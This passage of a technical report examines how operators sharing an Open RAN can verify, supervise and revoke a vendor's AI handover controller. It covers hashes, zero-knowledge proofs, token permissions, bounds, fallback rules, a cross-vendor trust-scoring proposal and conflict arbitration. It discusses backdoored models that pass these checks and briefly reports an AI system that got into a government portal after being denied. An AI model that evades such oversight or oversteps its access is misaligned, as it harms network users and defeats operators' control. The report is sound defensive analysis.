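After these checks, D and the operators need to know that the approved model is the one in use. D can compute a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model, and compare it with the hash of the version it tested. Operators A and B can't do this because they have no access to D's RIC. They could instead ask for an attestation that includes the model's hash, but this has the same hardware risks as in protected aggregation.

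A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no special hardware. D first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, as with the sealed updates in joint training. For a given decision, D then proves that the committed model gives exactly this output for this input. A and B can verify the proof without seeing the model, so C's design stays secret.

Proving a decision takes much more computation than making it, so D would probably produce proofs afterwards, for only a sample of decisions. D would first have to commit to the full log of decisions, and A and B would then choose at random which ones to check. If D had used another model for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of exposing this.

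Neither method shows that the model makes good decisions. A backdoored model has a valid hash, and a proof verifies its bad decisions just as it verifies its good ones. If B overstates its load, the proof shows only that the right model processed a false number. C could use a similar proof to show that a secret model reached a certain score on D's test set. D would then know that the score was genuine, but with 3,000 test cases the bound would still be 0.1%.

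Katsis and colleagues suggest a watermark as another check on authenticity. C trains the model to give agreed answers to a few secret inputs, and D can later test those inputs to see whether it still has the same model. This is technically a harmless backdoor, so C should disclose it to the auditor. A watermark also proves less than a hash, because someone could change the model's other behaviour without changing those answers.

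### How much access to ask for

Which checks D can run depends on what C lets it see.

| Auditor's access | What becomes possible | What C gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Laboratory tests, shadow mode, statistical bounds | How the model behaves |
| Parameters and internal activations | Formal verification of small models, mechanistic auditing of language models, searches for simple triggers | The model's design |
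| Training data, code and random seeds as well | Checks on where the data came from; retraining the model to see whether the result matches | Almost everything needed to copy the product |

Only the last level addresses tampering with the randomness of training. C and the auditor could choose the random seed together before training starts, so that neither controls it, and the auditor could then repeat the training. This works only if C's software produces the same result each time, which C would have to plan for from the start.

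C could reasonably refuse D this much access, since D might buy from a competitor next year. An independent auditor could instead work on C's premises under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results and the hash of the model it examined. D would compare that hash with the hash of the file it received. The contract should require a new audit after each retraining, or at least a repeat of the proofs and new tests.

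If C only lets D query the model, D can still admit the xApp with narrower powers. D might let it move phones only between D's own cells, bar it from moving emergency calls, and cap the number of handovers it makes per minute. D should itself write and run the software that enforces these limits, so that they hold even if C's model contains a backdoor that nobody can find.

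## Supervising a model in service and withdrawing trust

After admitting C's xApp, D must keep checking it in service and be able to stop it quickly when a check fails. ITU's *Autonomous networks* (2023) likewise treats starting to trust a self-managing network and continuing to trust it as separate stages.

### Limits on every request

D can begin by restricting which functions the xApp can reach. Atalay, Maitra and colleagues (2022), in *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps*, describe how a malicious xApp on a RIC without such restrictions can read messages intended for other xApps and send commands to the base station in another xApp's name. They propose a server that issues access tokens. A token is a short signed record of who may use it, for what kind of access (such as reading or writing) and until when. The xApp attaches the token to its request, and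 the program that receives the request checks the signature before it responds.

D should grant only the permissions that the xApp's job requires. C's xApp has to read load and signal measurements and request handovers, but it doesn't need to change antenna tilt or transmit power. A program can verify a signed token without contacting the server, so an xApp that D has just banned could keep using an old token until it expires. D can issue tokens that last only a few minutes, or have the receiving program check with the server that a token is still valid, which Atalay and colleagues' design also allows.

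The xApp can still request harmful handovers when it has a valid token. D's enforcement program therefore has to compare each request with fixed bounds before passing it to the base station. The figures below are examples, and D could derive its own from the requests it recorded in shadow mode.

| What D limits | Example of a bound | What the bound prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Load of the target cell | No handover into a cell that is over 80% full | Overloading a neighbour |
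| Signal from the target cell | At most 3 decibels weaker than the current cell's | Dropped calls |
| Moves per cell | At most 10 phones a minute | Emptying a cell because of one bad forecast |
| Moves per phone | At most one every 10 seconds | Phones bouncing between cells |

Requests that each stay within these bounds can still add up to harm. At 10 phones a minute, the xApp could move 600 phones out of a cell in an hour, so D should also cap the hourly total and let only an engineer raise it. D should reject any request that breaks a bound and count the rejections, because a sudden rise can be an early sign of a broken model.

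TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, gives similar advice about AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own steps and calls other software to carry them out. Daws (2026) reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that the association urged operators to limit the agents' authority and verify their actions.

### A rule to fall back on

D also needs another way to steer phones when it stops the xApp, usually the conventional handover rule based on signal strength. The base station can apply this rule by itself, even if the RIC fails. The rule ignores load, so busy cells will fill up sooner, but engineers know how it behaves.

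D should switch to the rule automatically if the xApp misses its deadline several times, if its measurements stop arriving, or if it keeps breaking bounds. After a switch, D should keep using the rule for a set time, perhaps half an hour, because a faulty xApp could otherwise make the network alternate between the xApp's steering and the rule's, which might be worse than either. D should also practise the switch in a busy hour, when it would matter most. D can use the practice runs to measure how much service the district loses without the xApp, which it needs to know before it negotiates with C.

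### A verifier that infers a user's slice

Fixed bounds stop extreme requests but not a series of ordinary-looking bad ones. Soundrarajan and colleagues tried to detect unusual behaviour with a second, simpler model running beside the controller. Their controller divides radio capacity among three slices, one each for high data rates, low delay and large numbers of machines. Every 250 milliseconds it sets each slice's share and chooses one of three methods for scheduling that slice's users. It bases these decisions on each user's data rate, the number of packets sent and the amount of data waiting to go out.

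The verifier consists of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, such as whether more than a certain amount of data is waiting. It infers which slice a user belongs to from that user's measurements. The operator already knows the correct slice and uses the verifier's answer to see whether it matches. Each slice has a recognisable pattern of measurements when the controller behaves as it did in training. If the verifier starts to mistake low-delay users for machines, either their traffic has changed or the controller is treating them differently. The researchers chose decision trees because they are fast, whereas some methods of explaining a model's behaviour can take hours.

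The researchers tested the verifier on two versions of the controller, with 10,000 samples for each. It identified the right slice 82% of the time for the version designed for high data rates and 91% for the version designed for short queues. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The 82% partly reflects synthetic data, because the dataset had few samples for the high-data-rate version and the researchers used a generative model to bring the total up to 10,000.

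The high accuracy mainly shows that the three slices have different traffic, so Soundrarajan and colleagues go too far in taking it as evidence that the controllers are robust. The verifier never receives the controller's decisions as input, so it can detect a bad one only if that decision changes the users' later measurements. If a controller had learned in training to starve the machine slice, it would produce a very clear pattern, and the verifier would recognise the slice without raising an alarm. The method can't show an operator whether a decision is safe. The researchers themselves note that it checks for consistent behaviour and gives no formal guarantee.

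An error rate of 18% also produces far too many alarms if each error triggers one. At four checks a second, a controller that works normally would cause about 43 false alarms a minute for every user, or 62,000 a day. If one decision in 1,000 is bad and the verifier flags all of those, only about one alarm in 180 would be genuine, or about one in 90 with an error rate of 9%.

The verifier is more useful if the operator counts errors over many checks. In 1,000 independent checks, the operator should expect about 180 errors, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 220. Checks on one user 250 milliseconds apart are almost identical, so the operator has to sample different users at different times. A count of 300 would show that something had changed, but the cause might be a new phone app or a festival.

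For C's xApp, D should put more weight on direct measures of harm, such as dropped calls and phones that return to their old cell within seconds. Small changes take weeks to detect on rural cells, but severe failures show up quickly. Three cells that each handle 2,000 calls a day together carry about 250 calls in an average hour. D would expect one or two of those calls to drop at a normal rate of 0.5%, and 12 or 13 if the rate jumped to 5%. That increase is enough to justify switching to the conventional rule at once and investigating afterwards.

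### Passing warnings between companies

C may discover a fault before D does, because C sells the same model to other customers and the fault may appear first in one of their networks. C could then restrict the model in its own systems while D, unaware of the fault, continues to act on the model's output.

In July 2026, three Ericsson engineers proposed a standard way to pass on such warnings. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) defines a record called AgentToolMO, which would extend the data model that 3GPP uses for network management. The engineers define a tool as any program that an AI agent calls to observe or change the network. Each tool's record has a score from 0 to 100 and one of six states. Other vendors' systems can look up the record and subscribe to changes. The engineers present the figures below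 as adjustable defaults.

| State | When a tool enters it | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | On first registration | Work under closer monitoring |
| Trusted | After 7 days of learning with fewer than two anomalies; or from Monitored, with a score of at least 80 and 14 days without an anomaly | Everything within its permissions |
| Monitored | Score below 70 | The same, under closer monitoring |
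| Restricted | Score below 50, after at least 24 hours in Monitored | Read only |
| Revoked | Score below 20, after at least 4 hours in Restricted | Nothing |
| Deregistered | When the operator confirms removal | Nothing; the system archives its records |

A tool starts at 100 and loses points for five kinds of evidence: recommendations that drift from an approved baseline, access outside its permitted area, worse KPIs after its actions, inconsistent recommendations, and other anomalies. Each kind has a penalty from 0 to 100, which is multiplied by a weight. In one example, a faulty update makes a tool recommend the wrong antenna settings. The drift penalty of 60, multiplied by its weight of 0.3, subtracts 18 points. The tool loses another 10 points for worse KPIs and 3 for an anomaly, so its score falls to 69 and its status becomes Monitored.

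Tools that depend on the faulty one also lose points, but the penalty halves at each step and stops after three. If the first tool loses 30 points, the next three in the chain lose 15, 7.5 and 3.75. These limits keep one fault from shutting down everything connected to the faulty tool.

The warning message gives the tool's old and new state, the reason, the affected services and a recommended response. To find those services, the system searches a log of the changes the tool made in the previous 72 hours. In the example, it finds 847 configuration changes in 12 cells and traces them to three slices. An engineer can then start with the most important changes and leave other settings alone.

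### Testing the Ericsson proposal

Sharma and colleagues simulated three vendors' domains, covering the RAN, the core and the transport links between them, with 15 agents and 30 tools. Faults appeared at random, about one every two hours, and agents called each tool twice a minute. Each of the 1,000 runs represented 72 hours. For the comparison with direct links, they added a message connection between every pair of vendors.

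| Arrangement | Delay before the users of a faulty tool find out | Average number of affected services |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 3 hours on average | 7.71 |
| Each vendor monitors its own tools | Seconds within a company, 1.5 hours on average between companies | 3.82 |
| The same, plus direct links between vendors | 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between companies | 3.24 |
| Common standard | 0.055 seconds on average | 3.01 |

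The engineers acknowledge that the delays are mostly assumptions. For the common standard, they added three delays with assumed averages of 12.5, 29 and 13.5 milliseconds, so the simulation's average of 55 milliseconds follows directly from those assumptions. None of these figures came from a deployed network. The simulation can show what happens if warnings arrive that fast, but not whether they would in practice.

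The numbers of affected services are harder to explain. Sharma and colleagues say they calculated them as the number of calls to the faulty tool before anyone detected the fault, which is the delay multiplied by the call rate. But three hours at two calls a minute makes 360 calls, not 7.71. For the common standard, the same calculation gives about 0.002 calls, not 3.01. Several calls can affect the same service, so 360 calls might affect only eight services, but the paper gives no rule for converting calls into services.

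Three of the four results fit a simple pattern. A fault affects about three services immediately and then 1.6 more for every hour it goes unnoticed. With separate vendor schemes, the overall average delay is 33 minutes, which would give 3.9 services, close to the reported 3.82. On this pattern, an extra half-second would make almost no difference, but the engineers report that raising the standard's delay from 55 to 500 milliseconds increases the number of affected services from 3.01 to 3.22. The standard's small advantage over direct links therefore has no clear explanation, and an operator shouldn't choose between them on that basis.

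Even if the figures are taken at face value, direct links achieve 95% of the standard's reduction compared with having no scheme. The standard's main advantage is that each vendor implements it only once, whereas every pair of vendors needs its own direct link, just as it would need its own private agreement on model formats. With only three vendors, that means three implementations or three links. In the rural district, C has to warn D, and D has to warn A and B. The companies could set up those three connections as ordinary automated messages without waiting for 3GPP.

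The engineers also tested whether the reduced penalties identified the right tools. Precision was 68.3%, so about 32 of every 100 tools the scheme restricted were working properly. Recall was 91.7%, so it missed about 8 of every 100 tools that a fault had affected. The engineers argue that an unnecessary restriction does less harm than a missed fault. This is reasonable if the operator has a good fallback, but an operator without one may lose service each time the scheme restricts a working tool.

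The recall might be lower in a real network. A tool with a perfect score loses at most 15 points when a tool it depends on fails, which leaves it at 85 and still Trusted. In the simulation, about 36 faults hit 30 tools in three days, so many tools had probably lost points already and a small penalty was enough to change their state. If faults are rare, most tools will have high scores and the same penalties will change few states. The paper also contradicts itself on how much to reduce the penalties for safety-critical slices, recommending strong reduction in one place and weak reduction in another, so operators should test this setting themselves.

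### Why revoking a trusted tool takes 28 hours

Under the default settings, a Trusted tool has to spend 24 hours in Monitored and 4 hours in Restricted before the system can revoke it, however low its score falls. The waiting times prevent a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, from shutting down a good tool. But a Monitored tool keeps its write access, and a controller that acts four times a second could do a lot of harm in those 24 hours. By contrast, a new tool that commits a critical violation while in Learning loses all access immediately.

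The score can also delay action. In the engineers' example, a tool loses 15 points for access outside the permitted area, so one with an otherwise clean record would still score 85. Drift, worse KPIs and anomalies have weights of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. Even if all three penalties reached 100, the tool would lose 75 points and, without other deductions, keep 25, which is above the threshold for revocation.

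An operator can bypass the waiting times by changing the policy, because the system then re-evaluates every tool the policy covers. To revoke a tool with a score of 69, the operator would have to raise the revocation threshold above 69 and raise the other thresholds too. Any other tool with a similar score under the same policy would also lose its access. An operator that adopts the scheme should therefore give each third-party tool its own policy. It should also have an emergency stop that does not depend on scores, such as blocking all of a tool's requests in the program that enforces the bounds.

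The warning is more useful than the revocation. In the engineers' example, the other vendor's system stops using the tool and returns to its own settings as soon as it is notified that the tool is Monitored. D should do the same with any output from C that affects live traffic.

All of this depends on C reporting its own fault. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have a reason to under-report their own problems and exaggerate a competitor's, but leave a solution to future work and for now rely on logs that someone can examine afterwards. D should therefore calculate its own score for C's xApp from its own measurements and treat a warning from C as additional evidence. A missing warning may also mean the connection has failed. If C's system sends a short status message every minute, D can notice when the messages stop.

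### Industry work on trust between agents

Outside the RIC, the industry is working on similar problems for agents that handle faults, orders and complaints. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reported in November that TM Forum wants "to turn trust into proof". Recent incidents had drawn attention to the risks of autonomous agents. In one, an AI system got into an Australian government portal even though its first request was denied.

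A TM Forum survey of 130 operators suggests that such proof is scarce. Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. Operators had trouble showing that their systems followed the rules; the survey did not find that they were deploying AI faster than they could write rules for it. TM Forum has an interest in this result because it is developing a certification for the problem, but the gap is large, and D would face the same problem if A asked how D supervises C's xApp.

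TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture announced the certification in autumn 2026. According to TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026), it will assess how an operator governs AI, prepares its staff and assigns responsibility, but it has no release date. Such a certificate could show A that D has a sound procedure for stopping a model, but not that C's model works.

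A more technical project extends A2A, an open protocol for messages between AI agents. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* describes the telecoms version, A2A-T, which gives tasks and events a common structure so that agents from different vendors interpret them the same way. Operators approve step-by-step procedures, called playbooks, before agents start work. A gateway allows only permitted exchanges and blocks free-text commands that could introduce other instructions. A permanent log records each exchange between vendors and which agent was responsible, and the operator can replay the exchange later.

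The project team demonstrated the system in June 2026 on network faults, business customers' complaints and new orders. It projects that chains of agents could cut the time to resolve a fault by up to 80%, but this estimate is not a result from a live network. Approved playbooks suit tasks with a known sequence of steps. They would help less with C's xApp, because the risk is that it chooses the wrong phone or cell while following a normal procedure. A replayable log would help D in either case.

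Other projects cover an agent's identity and origin, not its behaviour. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) lists security for interactions between agents among the first projects in TM Forum's plan for operators that rely heavily on AI. Converge Digest's *NTT DOCOMO expands agentic AI trust framework* describes a white paper from NTT Docomo Global and its partners on combining lists of software and AI components with digital credentials for agents.

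### Notice, logs and rollback in the contract

D's contract with C should specify what each company must report and how quickly, and D's contracts with A and B should have matching terms. These deadlines are a reasonable starting point for negotiation.

| Event | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| C finds a fault that could affect live decisions | C tells D; D tells A and B | Automatic warning within 15 minutes; explanation within a day |
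| D stops the xApp | D tells A, B and C | Within 5 minutes |
| C plans an update | C tells D | Two weeks ahead, with test results |
| C plans to end support | C tells D | Six months ahead |

The warnings to A and B should state which model has a fault and what D has done about it, without listing the other operator's affected cells or slices.

C will report promptly only if hiding a fault costs more than admitting it. Suppose reporting a fault costs C €10,000 in repairs and lost fees, and C expects D to discover one in five hidden faults. Hiding the fault is then cheaper unless the penalty for concealment is above €50,000. The contract should therefore set a much higher penalty for late notice than for the fault itself. It should also say that a warning is not an admission of liability, so that C's lawyers have no reason to delay it.

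D should keep the log, because it enforces the limits and sees every request. Each entry needs the time, the hash of the model in use, the request, D's response and, for a changed setting, the old and new values. Sharma and colleagues' log allows only additions, but they concede that an attacker could still tamper with it unless the entries are signed. D also has reason to alter an embarrassing entry, so it should send A, B and C a hash of each day's log. They would learn nothing about one another's traffic from the hash, but could use it to detect any later change to the log.

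A search of the previous 72 hours is probably too short. If D starts the search only when it revokes a tool, 28 hours after the first warning, the search reaches back only 44 hours before that warning. A slow fault could have started months earlier. D could keep records of changes to network settings for a year, since they rarely concern individuals, but records of which phones the xApp moved fall under the stricter rules for traffic data.

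Rollback can restore settings but can't undo handovers, because the phones have since moved again. In the engineers' example, 847 changes in 12 cells come to about 70 per cell, and many probably overwrote earlier ones. For each setting, D therefore needs the value from before the first suspect change. It should also check that the current value is still the last one the faulty tool wrote. If someone has changed it since, an engineer should decide whether to restore the old value, because doing so could undo a deliberate correction. D should restore a few cells first and watch their KPIs, since the old settings may no longer suit the traffic.

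D may also want to return to an earlier version of the model, which requires the old file, the software that ran it and a licence to keep using both while D looks for a replacement. Without these, D may be too dependent on C to withdraw trust. *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap* (Daws, 2026) warns of a similar dependence on the software layer that connects AI agents, rather than on the underlying model. D should therefore own the connection between the RIC and its xApps, including the program that enforces the bounds, so that it can replace C's model without rebuilding the rest.

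A and B also need a right to act, because their customers suffer first. Each should be able to require D to stop using the xApp to steer that party's customers, without first proving a fault. D would then apply the conventional rule to those customers' phones.

After a withdrawal, C should have to identify the cause, and the repaired model should pass the admission checks again. Sharma and colleagues suggest an observation period before a tool can return, starting at 7 days and doubling with each further revocation, up to 56 days. D could apply the same rule to the limited release on a few cells.

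## Settling conflicts between controllers with different owners

C's xApp can pass every admission check, stay within D's limits and still harm the network, because other controllers act on the same or neighbouring cells. This can happen even when no controller is faulty or dishonest. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) cites sandbox tests of one xApp that maximised throughput and another that saved energy. Once their decisions began to oscillate, throughput could fall by half.

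### Three types of conflict

The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. Wadud and colleagues find its definitions hard to tell apart, so they explain them with examples like these:

- In a direct conflict, two controllers set the same parameter to different values. An energy-saving xApp lowers a cell's transmit power while a coverage xApp raises it.
- In an indirect conflict, one controller changes a parameter that engineers know affects another controller's KPI. A coverage xApp tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which a handover xApp is trying to prevent.
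- In an implicit conflict, nobody has recorded the link. A load-balancing xApp moves phones into a quiet cell while an energy-saving xApp lowers that cell's power.

An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one when an engineer records the link. Until then, the operator notices it only after service gets worse.

Where the controllers run also matters. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, distinguish conflicts within one RIC, between two RICs, and between layers, as when an xApp contradicts an rApp's policy before the rApp can react. They found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs, so companies depend on management interfaces or their own agreements. The rural district has this problem at its borders, because D's RIC cannot control A's cells.

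### When two successes make service worse

Suppose 22 phones on one of D's cells each need 3 Mbit/s, but the cell can carry only 60 Mbit/s. C's xApp moves six of them to A's empty border cell, which transmits at 40 watts and could serve all six. A's energy-saving controller detects that the cell is lightly loaded and cuts its power to 10 watts. At that power, the cell can carry only 6 Mbit/s to phones so far away.

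| Action | D's cell (Mbit/s) | A's cell (Mbit/s) | Total (Mbit/s) | A's transmit power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither controller acts | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 W |
| Only the xApp moves six phones | 48 | 18 | 66 | 40 W |
| Only A's controller cuts power | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 W |
| Both act | 48 | 6 | 54 | 10 W |
| Two phones move and A cuts power | 60 | 6 | 66 | 10 W |

When both act, each controller meets its own target. The load on D's cell falls from 100% to 80%, and A's transmit power falls by three quarters. But customers get 54 Mbit/s, less than if neither controller had acted.

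A fixed priority prevents this. If steering comes first, A has to keep its power at 40 watts and the total rises to 66. A then pays for electricity to relieve D's cell, and some of the six phones may belong to B's customers. If energy saving comes first, the phones stay where they are and the total is 60.

A shared target can give a better result. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) scores each option as U = T − w·P, where T is the throughput, P is the transmit power in watts and w is the value the operator puts on saving a watt. For any positive w, the last row of the table has the highest score. Neither controller would have proposed that option, because D's cell stays completely full, so finding it requires considering both cells together.

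Some conflicts have no such solution. If D had promised to keep its load at 80% and A had promised to stay at 10 watts, no arrangement could also give every phone 3 Mbit/s. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes conflicts that remain no matter which xApps the operator assigns, because the KPI contracts are incompatible. The companies then have to renegotiate the contracts.

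### Finding the conflict

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect because the RIC can compare all requests for the same parameter on the same cell before it sends any of them. In a design by the O-RAN Software Community, which develops an open-source RIC, every control request goes through a conflict manager that discards conflicting ones. The community left indirect conflicts for later.

To find indirect conflicts, Wadud and colleagues keep three lists: which xApps use each parameter, which KPIs each parameter affects, and which xApp is responsible for each KPI. When a KPI misses its target, the software looks up the latest parameter changes and follows the links. In the example, it would trace the phones' poor throughput to A's power cut, but only if A reported the cut and someone had recorded the link. Otherwise D would have evidence only that service got worse after the phones moved.

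The lists grow quickly. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 xApps that each adjust five shared parameters create about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. They trained neural networks to classify conflicts and report that these were 3.2 times faster than rules, with almost perfect accuracy. But most xApps are not open source, so they used synthetic data and a simulated network, which may not include all the ways commercial xApps conflict.

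### Fixed priorities in an over-the-air test

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to rank the controllers and reject the lower-ranked one's request. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) proposed running every xApp's request through a detector and a resolver inside the RIC. In simulation, this improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability.

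Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, then tested the framework over the air at an O-RAN test centre near Washington. They used one cell, two slices and three phones. Every 10 seconds, one xApp gave more capacity to the priority slice if it had more phones, and the other split capacity equally. With one phone on each slice, both xApps requested the same split. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first xApp requested about 58% of the capacity for that slice, while the second still requested 50%.

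The researchers ran the test ten times without arbitration and ten times with a rule that always rejected the second xApp's request. Without arbitration, the two xApps kept overwriting each other and throughput swung widely. With the rule, the average standard deviation of a phone's throughput fell 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbit/s. Average throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but it varied so much between runs that this gain may be chance.

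This is good evidence that arbitration stops oscillation on real radio equipment, but not that the arbitration favored the right xApp, because always rejecting the first xApp should have stopped the oscillation too.

A fixed ranking also can't adapt to an emergency. In June 2026, TM Forum showcased a project to resolve conflicts before they affect the live network. According to the software company Red Hat, which took part, the first phase used a fixed hierarchy, and the second adapts to the situation and to business value, with first responders in Stockholm as the test case.

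### Waiting for the last change to take effect

Ranking alone does not prevent a controller from reacting to old measurements. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied two agents on a 5G test system with simulated radio. One agent gave a slice more capacity to keep its delay low. The other detected unused capacity and lowered the cell's overall cap, which raised the delay again. Each agent acted every 5 seconds, but a change took about 7 seconds to show up in the measurements, so an agent could make two changes of two capacity blocks each before it measured the effect of the first change.

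Each agent declares its proposed change to the arbiter, which applies three published checks regardless of how the agent reached its decision: the slices' quotas must fit under the cap, the same setting must not have been changed in the last 8 seconds, and the change must be large enough to matter. If two proposals conflict, restoring a promised service level takes precedence over saving energy.

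| Arrangement (five runs each) | Movement of the cap after settling, in blocks | Time the second slice missed its throughput target | Time the protected slice missed its delay target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0.6% | 82.8% |
| Delay agent alone | 0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 8.4 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with the arbiter | 0.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

The arbiter stopped the cap from swinging and protected the second slice. However, that slice suffered most when the delay agent ran alone, so much of the harm came from one greedy agent rather than from the conflict. Fixed settings also protected the second slice almost perfectly, with fewer delay failures than the arbitrated agents. The simulated radio caused many of the delay failures in every arrangement, so their absolute level means little. Still, an operator testing an arbiter should also run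 the network without controllers, to check that the controllers are worth having.

### Compromise and negotiation

An arbiter can also look for a value between two requests. One method maximises the product of the controllers' satisfaction scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, an outcome that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a product of 0.09, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.25, so the arbiter chooses the balanced outcome. The arbiter needs to know each controller's score for each outcome, which a rival owner may withhold or exaggerate.

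Companies can instead let their agents negotiate. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents built on language models divide bandwidth and computing power between two slices. The agents exchange several rounds of counter-proposals because a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would favour whichever agent moved first. The language model sets the goals, and a conventional algorithm searches for a feasible division. These rounds take time, so negotiation suits dividing resources between slices better than deciding individual handovers. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) instead schedules which xApps are active at a given time, but a company is unlikely to let a competitor switch off its controller.

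### Testing a decision in a simulated copy

A simulated copy of the network, called a digital twin, lets an arbiter compare options before changing anything. *COMIX* (2025) resolves conflicts over transmit power this way. A risk is that the copy may be wrong.

Almohammedi and colleagues simulated seven cells to measure how much this matters. In the central cell, an energy-saving xApp asked for 10 dBm of transmit power (0.01 watts) and a coverage xApp asked for 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The arbiter chose among 21 power levels from 10 to 46 dBm. The researchers made the copy wrong by having it assume too much power in the neighbouring cells, then measured regret, the difference in score between the best option and the chosen one.

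With an accurate copy, an arbiter that always relied on it made the best choice. When the copy overstated the neighbours' power tenfold, an error of 10 decibels, the arbiter's regret rose to 11.19 and throughput fell to about 53 Mbit/s. The researchers' own arbiter compares each prediction with the actual result and keeps a running average of the error, giving the latest error a weight of 30%. When the average reaches 1, the arbiter returns to the best setting found so far in the live network. This kept regret at 0.55 and throughput at about 64 Mbit/s. A steady error of 1.5 would trigger the switch after four steps, while a steady error of 0.9 would never trigger it.

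The test conditions favored this method. The copy was exact for the first ten steps, so the arbiter could learn a nearly perfect fallback, and the best setting in the live network never changed afterwards. In a real network, the best setting may change, leaving the arbiter with a poor fallback. The warning about blind trust has stronger support, because always granting the energy-saving request worked better than always trusting the copy when averaged over all the errors and energy weights tested.

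### When to leave a conflict alone

Every intervention uses computing and signalling and disturbs a controller that may be doing useful work, and some conflicts end without one. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) therefore sorts conflicts into three groups: tolerate, defer for another look, and mitigate (intervene now). Its software estimates the damage a conflict would do, how much of that damage an intervention would prevent, and the overhead and disruption it would cause. After two deferrals, the software has to intervene.

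In October 2026 they reported results from 30 simulated runs with four xApps, which managed handovers, load, coverage and energy. The software detected about 118 conflicts per run. It deferred 66.8%, mitigated 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its net utility per intervention, the estimated benefit minus the cost, was 3.9 times that of always intervening.

| Rule | Interventions per run | Net utility per intervention | Net utility per detected conflict |
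|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Intervene whenever the estimated benefit exceeds the cost | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

The last column, net utility, matters more to an operator because it includes the cost of intervening. By that measure, triage did worse than always intervening, and the simple rule in the last row did best. The triage software made 47.6% of its interventions only because it had run out of deferrals. The researchers calculated all the scores with their own formula and did not measure what happened to the network after each decision.

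In a second study, published in November, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with each decision changing the conditions for the next. Every half second, a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp requested conflicting transmit powers. The software predicted the weakest phone's signal after both requests and allowed for an error of 3.36 decibels, a margin that had covered 95% of past errors.

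Suppose the limit is −95 dBm, and one xApp asks to raise power by 1 decibel while the other asks to cut it by 1 decibel. The requests cancel out, so the predicted signal equals the current signal. If that signal is −90 dBm, even the worst expected error leaves it above the limit, and the software tolerates the conflict. At −102 dBm, even the best case is too weak, so the software blocks the power cut. At −95 dBm the result is uncertain, so the software delays the cut and checks again.

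Over 20 runs, triage averaged 80.2 Mbit/s, compared with 76.8 for a fixed priority for coverage and 68.4 without arbitration. It used slightly less energy than either. In the one run for which the researchers give a breakdown, triage mitigated 280 of 400 conflicts, 30% fewer than the fixed priority did. But it deferred another 101, which also withholds the power cut, and left only 19 (about 5%) alone.

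The signal was below the limit in 58.2% of readings with triage and 78.5% with fixed priority. This is odd, because fixed priority blocked every power cut and triage let some through. The researchers credit the way triage manages each intervention, but that does not explain how allowing more power cuts led to a stronger signal. Their statistical guarantee applies only to the few conflicts that the software tolerated, none of which led to a weak signal. An operator should want the signal result explained before replacing fixed priority with triage.

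### When the arbiter has a stake

All these experiments assume an arbiter designed to get the best result for the whole network. In the district, a company runs the arbiter and could make it favour that company without breaking any rule, because somebody has to choose some of the values in its formulas. In Almohammedi and colleagues' simulation, raising the energy weight from 0.1 to 5 moved the best setting from about halfway between the two requests to exactly what the energy-saving xApp requested. In the October triage study, the operator decides how critical each KPI is. Even deferral can favour one side, as it did when the November software held back the power cut but let the power increase through.

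Closed xApps make such bias harder to challenge, because A cannot show what C's xApp would have done under another decision. They hinder arbitration itself less, because Natanzi and Tang's arbiter needs only the declared effect of each request, which a company can disclose without revealing its model. The declaration could be false, so someone has to compare it with what the network does afterwards.

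| Arbiter | Main advantage | How it could favour a company | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the operators | Quick decisions and direct control of its own equipment | It can rank its own customers first and learn a rival's needs from the requests | Guests on a host operator's equipment, with a strong service agreement |
| Neutral host | It sees all traffic on the shared cells and sells no mobile contracts | It can favour its larger customer, or whatever earns it the most fees | Conflicts on the shared cells |
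| Agreed rule | Every company knows the order and limits in advance | Whoever drafts the rule can choose weights that suit it | Conflicts between cells with different owners |

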